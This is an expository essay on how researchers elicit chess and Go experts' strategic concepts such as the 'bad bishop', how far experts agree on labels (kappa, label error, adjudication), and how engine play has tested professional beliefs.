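### Asking about one position at a time

Možina and colleagues turned to a method called argument-based machine learning. Možina (2018) explains the idea in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* with a medical example. A physician would struggle to write general rules for diagnosing pneumonia, but can easily diagnose a particular patient and explain the diagnosis.

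An ordinary rule-learning program searches for combinations of features that separate the bad bishops from the others. In the argument-based version, an expert can attach a reason to a single position, and the program must then find at least one rule that covers the position and includes that reason. The expert can give a reason without numbers, such as "mobility is high", and the program works out the threshold from the labels.

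Možina and colleagues randomly chose 100 positions for learning and kept the other 100 for testing, with the same share of bad bishops in each half. They started with about 100 of Crafty's features and no reasons from the experts. The program learned four rules, which classified 72% of the test positions correctly. Always answering "not bad" would have scored 61%. They then repeated these steps:

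1. The program picked the learning position whose label its current rules predicted worst.
2. The researchers asked the experts why that bishop was bad, or why it wasn't.
3. They translated the answer into Crafty's features, or wrote a new feature if none fitted, and the program learned new rules.
4. The program looked for a counterexample, a position with the opposite label to which the new rules applied the same reason.
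5. The experts explained how the two positions differed, and the researchers added this to the original reason.

The first position chosen in this way contained a bishop that the experts had called "not bad". When the researchers asked why, the experts answered that the pawns of both players didn't seriously restrict its mobility. Crafty already had a mobility feature, but it treated any piece in the bishop's way as an obstacle. Možina recalls that a knight was blocking this bishop, and that the expert dismissed this because the knight could easily move. The researchers therefore wrote a new feature that counted the squares the bishop could reach if pawns were the only obstacles.

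With "mobility is high" as the reason, the program found a counterexample, a bishop the experts had called bad even though its mobility was high by the new measure too. The experts explained that more pawns stood on this bishop's colour, and that some of them were on central squares and made it harder for the bishop to be active.

This answer led to another feature, which added up the pawns on the bishop's colour, weighted by square. The experts helped to set the weights. In one of Guid's examples, a pawn on d5 counts 24, one on e6 counts 16 and one on a6 counts 2, for a total of 42. John Watson, whose definition the experts were following, considered pawns near the edge irrelevant in the middlegame, so they departed slightly from his definition by giving the a6 pawn any weight.

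The reason was now "mobility is high and the weight of the pawns is low", and the program found no further counterexamples. It produced a rule that a bishop is not bad if it can reach at least four squares and the pawns' total weight is at most 32. This rule covered 39 of the 100 learning positions, and the experts had called none of those bishops bad.

The program found the limits, four squares and a weight of 32, from the experts' labels. Neither expert had stated these numbers, so the labels contained information that the explanations lacked. We would expect this if masters can judge how much restriction is too much but can't state the amount.

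The method also doesn't require the experts to know what caused their judgments, and psychologists have good reason to doubt that they do. A stated reason only has to help predict the labels of other positions. If it doesn't, a counterexample will often show this.

### An explanation that could not become a feature

Možina and colleagues could not turn one of the experts' explanations into a rule. The experts had called a bishop bad because its own pawns blocked both its diagonals, and the researchers wrote a feature for this. The program then found another bishop that was blocked in the same way, but the experts had called it "not bad". They explained that this bishop and Black's queen together formed a dangerous attacking force that could seriously threaten White's king.

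A feature for this would have to register which squares near the king the two pieces could attack, how soon, and whether White could defend. Možina and colleagues judged such a feature practically impossible to write because it would depend on several very sophisticated features. The program then gave a different counterexample, which the experts explained by the bishop's mobility. The final rules do not include the attack, though they can still classify the attacking bishop correctly if its pawns or mobility happen to give the right answer.

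The problem may go back to the instructions that the experts set themselves for labelling. Players usually consider whether a bishop can soon escape from behind its pawns, but the tutoring program needed a judgment of the position as it stood. According to Guid, the experts agreed, after careful deliberation, on three conditions for calling a bishop bad in this sense:

- improving or exchanging it would notably change the evaluation in its owner's favour
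- the pawns, especially those of its own side, notably limit its chances of taking an active part
- its mobility is limited or doesn't matter for the evaluation

The new features all concern pawns and mobility, so they bear on the second and third conditions. The rules could not directly test the first, whether Black would benefit from exchanging the bishop. Black would probably want to keep a bishop that was helping to attack the king, which may be why the experts called it "not bad".

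That condition also means that whether players call a bishop "bad" depends partly on who stands better. A master who overestimates Black's attack may label the bishop wrongly even though everyone agrees on what "bad" means. A researcher could look for such errors by using an engine to evaluate the position before and after the bishop is exchanged for an enemy piece.

### Where the improvement came from

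After eight rounds, the experts had supplied seven arguments and the researchers had added five new features. The rules now classified 95 of the 100 test positions correctly, up from 72. With so few test positions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, but even 89% would be a large improvement.

The improvement could have come from the new features alone, or from forcing the program to use the experts' reasons as well. To find out, Možina and colleagues gave the new features to ordinary learning programs without the reasons. These also improved, but not as much. Guid gives figures for a later version of the experiment, which had 14 rounds and added six features:

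| Method | Crafty's features only | With the new features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 71% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 89% |
| Rule learning without arguments | 73% | 91% |
| Rule learning with arguments | – | 94% |

The new features raised the rule learner's accuracy by 18 percentage points. The arguments added three more, but that is six positions out of 200 and could easily be chance. Asking "why?" therefore seems to have helped mainly by showing the researchers which features were missing. The conversations were still useful, because nobody had written those features beforehand.

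The 94% is also less reliable than the 95% in the earlier study. Guid tested the rules by cross-validation, in which a program repeatedly learns from nine tenths of the positions and is tested on the rest. This keeps the program from learning the labels it is tested on, but the experts had suggested the new features while discussing positions from the same set of 200. In the earlier study, they discussed positions from the learning half.

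Krivec and Guid much preferred this method to writing rules by hand, which they described as slow and hard, mainly because it is difficult to think of everything that might matter. Možina and colleagues concluded that formalising the concept was "beyond the practical ability of our chess experts". That is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't show that the concept resists definition, because the same two experts supplied nearly all the ideas in the final rules once they had particular positions to compare. They seem to have had much more trouble recalling the relevant considerations and fitting them together than putting each one into words.

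### How much the labels can bear

Rules learned from half of the experts' labels predicted 95% of the other half, so Krivec and Guid must have applied the word "bad" fairly consistently. They must also have based it mostly on pawns and mobility, since a few features of that kind reproduced their verdicts.

The experts' labels could follow a regular pattern and still be wrong, for example if the experts merely counted pawns, so the result is weak evidence that other masters would call the same bishops bad. Možina and colleagues report one set of labels rather than a separate set from each expert, so readers cannot calculate how often the two agreed before they discussed a position. They also do not report asking either expert to label the same positions again later.

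Guid's thesis includes a revised version of a companion paper about the same work. It doesn't fill these gaps, but it does describe how the experts could change a label. When the program presented a bishop labelled bad that its rules had missed, they could give a reason, propose a feature, or decide that the bishop was good and correct the label. Guid doesn't report how many labels they corrected, and the number can't be inferred from the two versions of the data, which contain 78 and 80 bad bishops.

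Corrections of this kind are often improvements. Možina reports that experts quite often find errors in the data when they can't explain a case. In a project on distinguishing types of tremor, a physician realised that strong symptoms had been overlooked at the time of diagnosis and, after careful deliberation, changed it.

The experts look again only at positions where their labels conflict with the rules, so if they have mislabelled a bishop and the rules repeat the mistake, the position never comes up for review. Each correction also brings the labels closer to the rules, so agreement between the two can rise even if the rules get no better. The researchers could have guarded against this by having the experts also review some positions where rules and labels agreed, without telling them which were which. Možina acknowledges that the procedure also misses cases where the program gives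 the right answer for an unacceptable reason.

The experts' approval of the final rules is weak evidence that the rules are right. The experts found them closer to their own understanding than the initial rules, and consistent with the traditional definition. But they were likely to approve, because the rules were built from their own reasons to match their own labels.

The experts also had only two answers to choose from. A book introduction on the site of New In Chess, a chess publisher, proposes another category, the "double-edged" bishop, because its author finds existing views of good and bad bishops slightly simplified and misleading. Two titled readers told him that they at first thought some of his double-edged bishops had to be bad, but got used to his view as they read on. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a strong player's use of "bad" can shift after some reading.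 Krivec and Guid worked out a shared definition before labelling, so they may have agreed more than two masters who had never discussed the subject.

### Rules for an endgame with a known solution

Guid and his colleagues also drew rules from an expert for an ending that computers have solved completely, king, bishop and knight against a lone king. The stronger side can nearly always force checkmate, but the technique is notoriously difficult. The stronger side has to drive the defending king into a corner of the bishop's colour, and the opponent can claim a draw if checkmate takes more than 50 moves. A database called a tablebase gives the value of every position under perfect play.

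Guid and his colleagues combined the tablebase with the expert's knowledge to produce instructions for a chess textbook. The instructions come from an ordered set of rules, each with a goal for the player, and they allow moves that are not the fastest. With perfect play, mate never takes more than 33 moves, so a student has room for some slower moves.

Rules like these can be tested against a tablebase. A program follows them for the stronger side, starting from every winning position, while the tablebase supplies the best defence. If the rules sometimes fail to give mate in time, the test identifies the positions where they went wrong. The expert may have forgotten an exception or stated a goal too loosely, and the test will reveal the mistake even if every master shares it.

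In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* (2006), Sadikov and Bratko had already tried to derive understandable strategies from solved endings, including king and queen against king and rook. Their method automatically divides an ending into stages with different objectives and learns a separate way to evaluate positions in each stage. They wanted it to play like a human expert, reaching each goal reliably but not necessarily as fast as possible.

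A tablebase can show that a set of instructions wins, but not that it describes how masters think about the ending. Two different plans might both give mate from every position, and only players could say which one matched their own thinking. For the bad bishop, the question is how players use a term, so the closest substitute for a tablebase would be labels from masters who had taken no part in the study. If the final rules matched those labels nearly as well as they matched Krivec and Guid's, they would have captured something that strong players share. A much poorer match would suggest that the rules describe only how Krivec and Guid use the term.

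## How far strong players agree, and what that implies for labels

Krivec and Guid produced one joint set of labels, so it is unclear whether other masters would call the same bishops bad. No published figure seems to exist for how often strong chess or Go players agree that a named strategic concept applies to a position. Annotators have published many assessments, and a few researchers have measured agreement on related questions, but all of this evidence is indirect.

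### Published chess assessments

*Chess Informant*, a periodical of annotated games, uses symbols instead of words so that players can read it whatever their language. Seven of the symbols match the steps of the players' evaluation scale. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, took 649,698 assessed positions from the first 85 volumes of *Chess Informant*, covering games from 1966 to 2002. They used the assessments to adjust the engine Crafty to rank positions in much the same order as the annotators.

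Even a sample this large can't show how far annotators agree, because Gomboc and colleagues don't compare two players' assessments of the same position. They mention that some annotators are known for their accuracy and others are notorious for inaccuracy, and they suggest checking each annotator's symbols against a program. That would expose the careless annotators, but two careful ones could match the program equally well and still disagree with each other.

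Annotators also choose when to give an assessment. About 99% of the symbols for a decisive advantage favour the player who has just moved, perhaps because annotators like to give a verdict after a strong move. Gomboc and colleagues warn that a program learning from these symbols could wrongly conclude that having the next move is a disadvantage. More than a third of all the symbols mark a decisive advantage, so agreement on the annotated positions would probably be higher than on ordinary middlegames, where the advantage is harder to see.

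The symbol for an unclear position causes a different problem because its meaning varies. In *Chess Informant*, it probably means that neither side has a clear advantage. In *Nunn's Chess Openings*, it can stand for equality, and elsewhere it may mean only that the annotator could not or would not commit to an assessment. Two annotators could therefore use different symbols for a position they understand the same way.

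Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, came closer to comparing annotators. They used a commercial database of 86,767 annotated games, many with notes by grandmasters, and focused on the symbols given to moves, from "??" for very poor to "!!" for very good. When two moves in the same position had different symbols, they inferred which one the annotators preferred. They expected annotators to differ in how they used the symbols, with one writing "?" where another would write "??", but to agree on which of two moves was better. Fewer than 0.2% of the resulting preferences directly contradicted each other.

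This apparent, almost perfect agreement may partly reflect how few chances annotators had to contradict each other. A contradiction normally requires two people to mark the same two moves in the same position, and after the opening most positions occur in only one game. Wirth and Fürnkranz don't report how many preferences came from more than one annotator, and they discarded the rare cases in which a single move had conflicting symbols. Annotators can also consult colleagues, books and computers, so two who agree may have relied on the same analysis. They mostly write about important or interesting games, so the positions they mark are not a random sample.

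### Go professionals and the same position

Measuring agreement properly requires giving the same positions to several players. A Japanese series did this on a small scale in Go, according to *Takemiya's experiment* (Fairbairn, 2019), a forum thread that relays some of the results second-hand. Takemiya Masaki, a veteran professional, and several younger professionals chose moves in positions from games Takemiya had played in 1985.

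In one position, five professionals chose four different moves, and none chose the move Takemiya had played in the game. Ueno Asami took only five seconds to decide that hers was "the only move". Fukuoka Kotaro and Onishi Ryuhei chose the same point, but Fukuoka planned to invade a corner, while Onishi wanted to mark out territory on the right side. A forum member checked the position with a Go program, which gave all these moves and Takemiya's almost the same chance of winning, between 60.1% and 60.7%.

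The professionals may therefore have agreed about who stood better and had several good moves to choose from. In another position, Ueno and Onishi both thought Black was behind. They also thought of the same move first and rejected it for fear of the same reply, but then chose different moves. A researcher who recorded only moves would have missed how similarly Ueno and Onishi saw the position, and would also have missed a real difference between Fukuoka and Onishi.

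Fairbairn describes three positions from Takemiya's games, and in all three Takemiya later preferred a different move from the one he chose in 1985. This is poor evidence about how consistent a player is from week to week, because 34 years had passed and computer programs had changed how professionals play. The series was also meant to bring out differences between generations, so its positions may have produced more disagreement than usual.

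### Two reasons to disagree

Two masters may disagree about whether a bishop is "bad" because one has overlooked a pawn move, or because one judges by the colour of the squares the pawns stand on and the other by the bishop's mobility. Analysing the position can reveal the missed move, but to resolve the difference in meaning, the masters would have to agree on a definition.

A researcher could test whether two masters disagree about the position or only about the word by asking about the facts behind the label: which pawns are stuck, which squares the bishop can reach, and whether its owner would be glad to exchange it. If the masters give the same answers but different labels, they are using the word differently. If their answers differ, at least part of the disagreement is about the position.

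Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) built a similar check into software for experts who classify sleep recordings, described in *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format*. When experts disagree, each selects the written rule that supports their answer and rates their confidence that each of its conditions holds. Two experts might agree that a certain brain wave is present but apply different rules, or cite the same rule but disagree about whether the wave is present.

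Clearer instructions can remove some disagreement about what terms mean. For *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (2023), two annotators labelled textbook sentences that discuss and evaluate chess moves. Their agreement was moderate to substantial on the first tenth of the data, and "almost perfect" on a larger sample after the researchers addressed problems in the guidelines. The annotators may also have improved with practice, and they were interpreting sentences, not positions. Masters who accept the same definition of a bad bishop could still disagree about whether a pawn will be able to move.

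It would also help to have the same masters label the positions again a few weeks later. If each repeats 95% of their own answers but two masters agree with each other on only 85%, occasional slips can't explain most of the disagreement. The masters must differ in some lasting way, either in how they use the word or in how they understand such positions.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people can agree quite often without looking at the board. If each calls 90% of bishops "not bad" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

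κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the proportion of cases on which two people agree, and P_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if two people agree less often than chance would predict (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

As a hypothetical example, suppose two masters separately label 200 bishops. Each calls 78 of them bad, or 39%, the same share as in Krivec and Guid's original data:

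| | Second master: bad | Second master: not bad |
|---|---|---|
| First master: bad | 63 | 15 |
| First master: not bad | 15 | 107 |

They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. By chance, both would say "bad" on 0.39 × 0.39 = 15.2% of positions and both would say "not bad" on 0.61 × 0.61 = 37.2%, so chance agreement (P_e) is 52.4%. Kappa is (0.850 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524), or about 0.68. On a widely used scale, this counts as "substantial" agreement, though James notes that researchers don't all accept the scale's thresholds. He also recommends reporting the uncertainty. With only 200 positions, the true kappa could plausibly be from about 0.58 to 0.79.

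Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare concepts. If two masters each find a feature in 5% of positions and agree on 93%, almost all of that agreement comes from positions where neither finds it. Their kappa is only about 0.26, and when one reports the feature, the other does so just 30% of the time.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. Weighted kappa suits the seven-step evaluation scale better because it gives partial credit for close answers, so "equal" against "small advantage" counts as a smaller disagreement than "equal" against "decisive advantage".

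### The nearest figures from chess

The closest evidence from chess comes from studies of computer-written commentary. For *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built software that checks factual claims in such commentary, for instance that a queen attacks a certain bishop. They report that the software's agreement with people fell within the range of those people's agreement with each other.

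The factual checks leave out purely strategic claims, which the software can't verify. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often players would agree that a bishop is bad.

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) had chess experts compare comments written by several programs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.54 for the correctness of the comments and lower for qualities such as relevance and fluency. Players may therefore agree more about facts than about matters of taste. Judging a bishop to be bad depends on both facts about the pawns and how the player uses the word "bad", so these figures don't show how much players would agree on such a judgment.

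Some researchers have used concept labels without reporting how far the experts agreed. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used 240 positions labelled with six strategic concepts by experts with ratings above 2200. They chose positions that clearly showed each concept. That is sensible for teaching examples, but even high agreement on them would be weak evidence that experts agree on borderline cases.

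A study to fill this gap would need only a few people. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), 12 raters each judged the same 15 chess positions after reading commentary. A dozen masters could each label the same few hundred bishops, but without commentary, since it might influence them all in the same direction.

### From agreement to label error

A researcher can estimate from kappa how many labels are wrong only by making assumptions about how the labellers err. The simplest assumptions are that every position has a right answer, that each master is equally likely to err on any position and in either direction, and that the two masters err independently.

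Let e be the chance that a master gets a position wrong. With only two possible labels, the masters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so in the example above:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.85

The solution below one half is e = 0.082, so each master mislabels about 8.2% of positions. They disagree on 15%, nearly twice as many, because when one master is wrong, the other is usually right.

Against one master's labels, a network that always gave the right answer would therefore score only 91.8% on average. A network that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the master's, would score:

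0.95 × 0.918 + 0.05 × 0.082 = 0.876

The network would therefore match the master 87.6% of the time, including cases where both make the same mistake. Under the same assumptions, a measured score of 80% means that the network is right about 86% of the time.

In practice, scores do seem to depend on how far the experts agree. *MATCH* (2026), a study of software that tags scientific articles with concepts, reports that the software tended to score higher in fields where two experts agreed more often about which tags were relevant. The study suggests that the experts' disagreement may explain part of the low scores. Another possibility is that concepts in some fields are harder for both people and software to apply.

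James cites a warning by Richie and colleagues against treating agreement between people as a hard limit on a machine's performance. In this example, the two masters agree on 85% of positions, but a perfect network would score 91.8%. A network trained on one master's labels could score even higher by learning that master's particular mistakes, but it would then judge bishops less accurately.

Taking the majority view of three such masters would reduce the label error to about 1.9%. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same position, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. A perfect network would then score 98.1%.

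### Shared mistakes

These estimates depend heavily on the masters' errors being independent, which is doubtful because some positions are harder than others. Suppose the masters make all their mistakes on half of the positions. If they still agree on 85% overall, each is wrong on 9.2% of all positions, only slightly more than before, but a majority vote of three is now wrong on 4.4%.

Shared training can do more damage. Suppose all the masters learned a wrong rule, such as counting every pawn on the bishop's colour, that gives the wrong answer for 10% of bishops. Each master also departs from the rule's answer by accident on 8.2% of positions, independently of the others. Two masters will still agree about 85% of the time, because their agreement depends only on how often they slip in applying the rule.

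| How the masters err | Two masters agree | One master is wrong | Majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on any position | 85% | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Independently, on the harder half only | 85% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Independent slips plus a shared wrong rule | 85% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

A researcher who saw only the 85% figure could not tell which row was correct. Adding more masters would not fix the labels in the last row, because the majority's error rate would settle at 10% instead of falling towards zero. A network that always gave the right answer would score only 88.5% against the majority's labels, while one that had learned the wrong rule would score 98.1%.

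If the masters all applied the same rule without slips, and that rule gave the wrong label for 10% of positions, they would still agree on every position and kappa would be 1. Statistics based only on their agreement cannot detect this shared error, which a whole profession could in principle make.

James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree while reinforcing the same biases, and that tight time limits can raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgments. If masters had only five seconds for each bishop, for example, they might agree more often than after careful study because they all just counted pawns. Researchers should therefore recruit players with different teachers and traditions, and give them enough time to check their first impressions.

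### Reviewing disagreements

Adjudication, in which experts review the cases they disagree about, is one remedy for mistakes that only some of them make. Researchers have tested it on a large scale in sleep medicine. Technologists label each 30-second window of a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and other signals as waking or one of four stages of sleep. They have a detailed manual for this, while chess players have none for identifying bad bishops. Even so, an earlier study found that experts agreed on only about 82.6% of windows on average.

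In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 experts score recordings of 12 patients in panels of three. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). Three people have more chances to disagree than two, but that doesn't fully explain the difference from the earlier study, because the average pair would have agreed on only about 71% of windows even if every split had been two against one. Half of the patients had Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease, and the experts disagreed more about them than about the healthy ones.

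The experts then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. Each could see the other two experts' current answers and any reasons from earlier rounds, and had to choose a stage again and cite a rule from the manual. After three rounds, they still disagreed on 37% of the disputed windows, or about 16% of all windows. Disputes were especially likely to last when only some of the experts cited a particular feature, such as slow brain waves.

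In earlier trials where experts talked face to face or by video, Schaekermann and colleagues noticed that discussions could lean towards the most dominant people or those who seemed most expert. In the main study, they therefore hid the experts' identities and had them communicate in writing. Chess researchers would have even more reason to do this, because a master rated 2300 may well defer to a grandmaster rated 2700, even when the master has noticed something the grandmaster missed.

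Greater agreement after a review doesn't prove that the answers are better. The sleep experts had no independent record of the true stages, and some may have changed their answers only because two colleagues disagreed with them. In chess, players can test some arguments on the board. If one master claims that advancing a pawn can free the bishop, the others can look for a reply that stops it.

Adjudication doesn't correct a mistaken rule that all the masters share, because they review only the positions they disagree about. As with Krivec and Guid's labels, adding some undisputed positions to the review would help, though the masters might just apply the same rule again.

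### Keeping the split

Some disagreements should remain in the data. One of the sleep experts thought that "truly subjective cases" should be recognised as such, not forced into agreement. James describes soft labels, which record the proportion of people who chose each answer. If two masters out of three call a bishop bad, its label is 0.67 instead of "bad". Training then rewards a network for treating the bishop as a close case, for example by giving it a 60% chance of being bad.

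With only three masters, though, a split doesn't prove that the bishop is a borderline case. In the first hypothetical example, every position has a right answer, but three masters would still split on 22.5% of positions because they make mistakes independently. A review can help to distinguish mistakes from borderline cases. If the master who disagreed looks again, sees the pawn advance and changes their answer, the split was due to an oversight. If all three agree about the pawns and still give different labels, they probably use the word differently.

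A researcher should therefore store each master's first answer, final answer and reasons. Collecting the reasons in a fixed form may not make agreement harder to reach. In a pilot study by Schaekermann and colleagues, agreement rose from about 63% to 86% in panels that had to cite rules, and from about 66% to 83% in panels that wrote free comments. The two groups of panels scored different kinds of patients, so the comparison doesn't show that citing rules works better.

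With these records, the researcher could score a network separately on the bishops the masters agreed about from the start, those they agreed about only after analysis, and those they never agreed about. A low score on the first group would be a stronger sign that the network lacks the concept than a low score on the last, because the masters' labels for the last group would also match each other poorly.

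## Expert opinion checked against engines and exact solutions

Comparing masters with a much stronger player might reveal mistakes that they all make, which comparing them with one another can't do. Go professionals got such a player in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best, by four games to one. DeepMind didn't release the program, but in February 2017 an update made Leela, a public program, at least as strong as the best professionals. Programs modelled on the later AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against themselves, so professionals' beliefs did not influence them. Records of professional games from before and after 2017 show which of those beliefs professionals kept.

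### Professional moves before and after 2017

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. For each move, they used the Go program Leela Zero to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's preferred move. The difference between the two estimates is how much the player's choice lowered their chance of winning compared with the program's choice.

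Before Leela's release, the average move lowered the player's win probability by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, that loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Professionals had already been improving, but only by about 0.007 points per quarter, and the release added 0.116 points to that quarterly rate. Large mistakes also became rarer, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 points.

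Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so someone who lost 2.47 points on every move, against an opponent who lost nothing, would give up about 37 points. Professionals had little chance to notice this because their opponents were making mistakes of the same size, and the losses largely cancelled out.

To check whether professionals improved after 2017 because of the new programs, Choi and colleagues compared players from China and South Korea with players from Japan, where there was less interest in the programs. The Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more. Players under 28 also improved more than older ones. Both results suggest that the programs caused the improvement.

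It is less clear what the players learned. The study scored moves with Leela Zero, and professionals were studying with it and similar programs, so a player who memorised the openings it rates highly would score better without understanding them. A later version of the study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), reports that players' moves also came to match the AI's suggestions more often. The improvement was largest early in the game, where memorising is easiest. The study is therefore strong evidence that professionals adopted the programs' recommendations, but weaker evidence that they became better at judging unfamiliar positions. Using an unrelated engine to score their moves in later, unrehearsed positions would be a fairer test of whether their judgment improved.

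### Standard patterns in the corner

Go professionals had written down some of their beliefs before engines could check them. Over centuries, Go players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that are supposed to leave both sides about equal. Professionals who play a joseki therefore share the judgment that the resulting position is fair.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, traced these patterns through professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and considered only the first corner where the players fought, because stones elsewhere influence play in later corners. The five most popular patterns from before 2017 quickly fell out of use. Four of the five most popular patterns from after 2017 had been rare before, and the leading one rose from almost never appearing to 18.7% of all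 patterns played. By the programs' estimates, the new patterns were much better balanced than the old ones.

Professionals also began to choose from fewer patterns. The four most common had accounted for 8% to 13% of the total each year, but their share rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. About 200 equally popular patterns would give the first value, and about 20 would give the second.

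None of these figures measures how bad the old patterns were. A professional who learns that one sequence lowers the win probability by one percentage point and another doesn't lower it at all has good reason to stop playing the first entirely. An old joseki could therefore disappear even if the judgment behind it was only slightly wrong.

Ke Jie, then the world's top player, was harsher after losing to AlphaGo in 2017, saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that AI's effect on opening theory was relatively small. It reports a burst of change around 2018 that was brief and modest by historical standards, and a larger upheaval in the mid-20th century. Both could be right, because a history of openings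 measures how much players changed their moves, and players can't adopt better moves that nobody has found.

The narrower choice of patterns also makes agreement among professionals weaker evidence. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those begun by the top tenth of players. If two of these players now agree that a corner is balanced, they may both have learned this from the same program, in which case their agreement adds little to the program's own evaluation.

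### The invasion at the 3-3 point

The best-known belief that professionals revised is about invading the corner. Players often open with a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges. This leaves room in the corner, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point and usually make a living group. In return, the first player gets a wall facing the rest of the board.

Go teachers used to advise against invading a corner early because the invader gained only a little territory and gave the opponent a wall, which is most useful while the board is nearly empty. Around the start of 2017, a new version of AlphaGo invaded early in online games against top professionals and beat them. Professionals soon began to play the early invasion too.

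Go players know this story well, but it doesn't show how many professionals held the old view or how strongly they held it. *The dual edges of AI* doesn't name the invasion in its main text, so the 18.7% for the leading new pattern may not be the invasion's share.

The old advice both described the wall and judged its value. Players now often explain that the invader can leave the wall with weak points, then play first somewhere else. A player who accepts this might conclude that the wall was never really thick, which is close to John Fairbairn's remark about "wannabe thickness". Another might still call it thick and say only that players had overvalued thickness. Both would now make the same invasion. AlphaGo's success is evidence against the value players used to place on the wall, but not against either use of the word "thick".

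### Equal for the engine, unequal for people

In chess, a similar gap can open between an engine's evaluation and an expert's even when neither is wrong. Suppose White has many moves that hold a draw, while Black has only one and loses after any other. With perfect play the position is a draw, and an engine that rates it 0.00 is right. But if human players find Black's only move 80% of the time, and the game is drawn whenever they do, White will score on average:

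0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.60

An expert who says "White is easier to play" is then right about these players, but White would score only 0.51 among players who find the move 98% of the time. Unlike the engine's evaluation, the expert's claim therefore depends on who is playing.

In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Park (2026) looked for such positions in real games. Park chose 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality, and collected results from about nine million games on the website Lichess in October 2025. For each position, Park calculated the skew, which is the difference between White's actual score and the score predicted by the players' ratings.

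Some skew would appear by chance, so Park randomly divided the players' accounts into two groups and used only games between members of the same group. If a skew were only noise, its size in one group would not help predict its size in the other. Park also compared each position only with others from the same opening, in case some openings suit White.

The slope relating the two groups' skews was 0.69. If White scored four points above the opening's average in one group, the best prediction for the other group was about 2.8 points above it. Measurement noise lowers the slope, and after correcting for it Park estimated a value near 1. The skews also reappeared in games from June 2026, even between players absent from the October data.

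Most of the skews were small, with a median of about 1.8 percentage points. But in 71 positions, the skew was at least five points in the same direction in both groups, about the effect of a 50-point rating difference. Some of these positions were sharp, with a tactical trick for one side to find. Others were quiet, including one from the Advance Variation of the Caro-Kann Defence, so tactical tricks can't be the whole explanation.

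Whose turn it is to move doesn't explain them either. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that at the same engine evaluation, tournament players score 2% to 3% less when it is their turn to move. They suggest that this is because the player to move has the first opportunity to blunder. The effect is absent from games between engines. When Park allowed for whose turn it was, the slope hardly changed.

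In the 71 positions, players on the side with the worse results also thought longer, taking about 4.2 seconds over their move, compared with 2.5 seconds for the other side and 3.2 in similar positions with little skew. This could mean that their side is harder to play, or that the opponent had chosen the line and studied it beforehand. Park points out that the data can't separate these explanations, and that only an experiment assigning players to positions at random could. The claim that White scores better in a given position is therefore well supported, but White being easier to play is only a plausible reason for it.

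The games were also mostly blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. The skews of players rated below 1500 had a rank correlation of 0.40 with those of players rated above 1800, so the pattern isn't limited to weak players. It might still be different in slow games between masters.

Park's study shows a real difference that experts could judge, but it did not ask any experts for their opinions, so we don't know whether they judge it correctly. Researchers could test this by showing masters some of the strongly skewed positions mixed with balanced ones and asking which side people find easier to play. The answer would also matter for experiments that score masters against an engine, as Chassy and colleagues did with Fritz 12. In those experiments, a master who answers "small advantage for White" because White usually wins such positions would lose a point even though the forecast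 was correct.

### Fast moves and good moves

Thinking time offers another way to check experts against an engine. If masters' first impressions are reliable, the moves they play quickly should be good.

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) tested this with more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional-level games played in person. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory, and recorded whether each remaining move was the engine's first choice. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result doesn't just reflect differences between fast and slow players.

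Faster moves were more often the best ones. In slow games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of about 2.3 percentage points in the chance of playing the engine's choice. The drop was still 1.8 points after Sunde and colleagues controlled for the time left on the clock, how much computation the engine needed, and the gap between the best and second-best moves. When they divided the moves into ten groups from fastest to slowest, the chance declined steadily across all ten, so the effect doesn't come only from obvious moves that players make at once.

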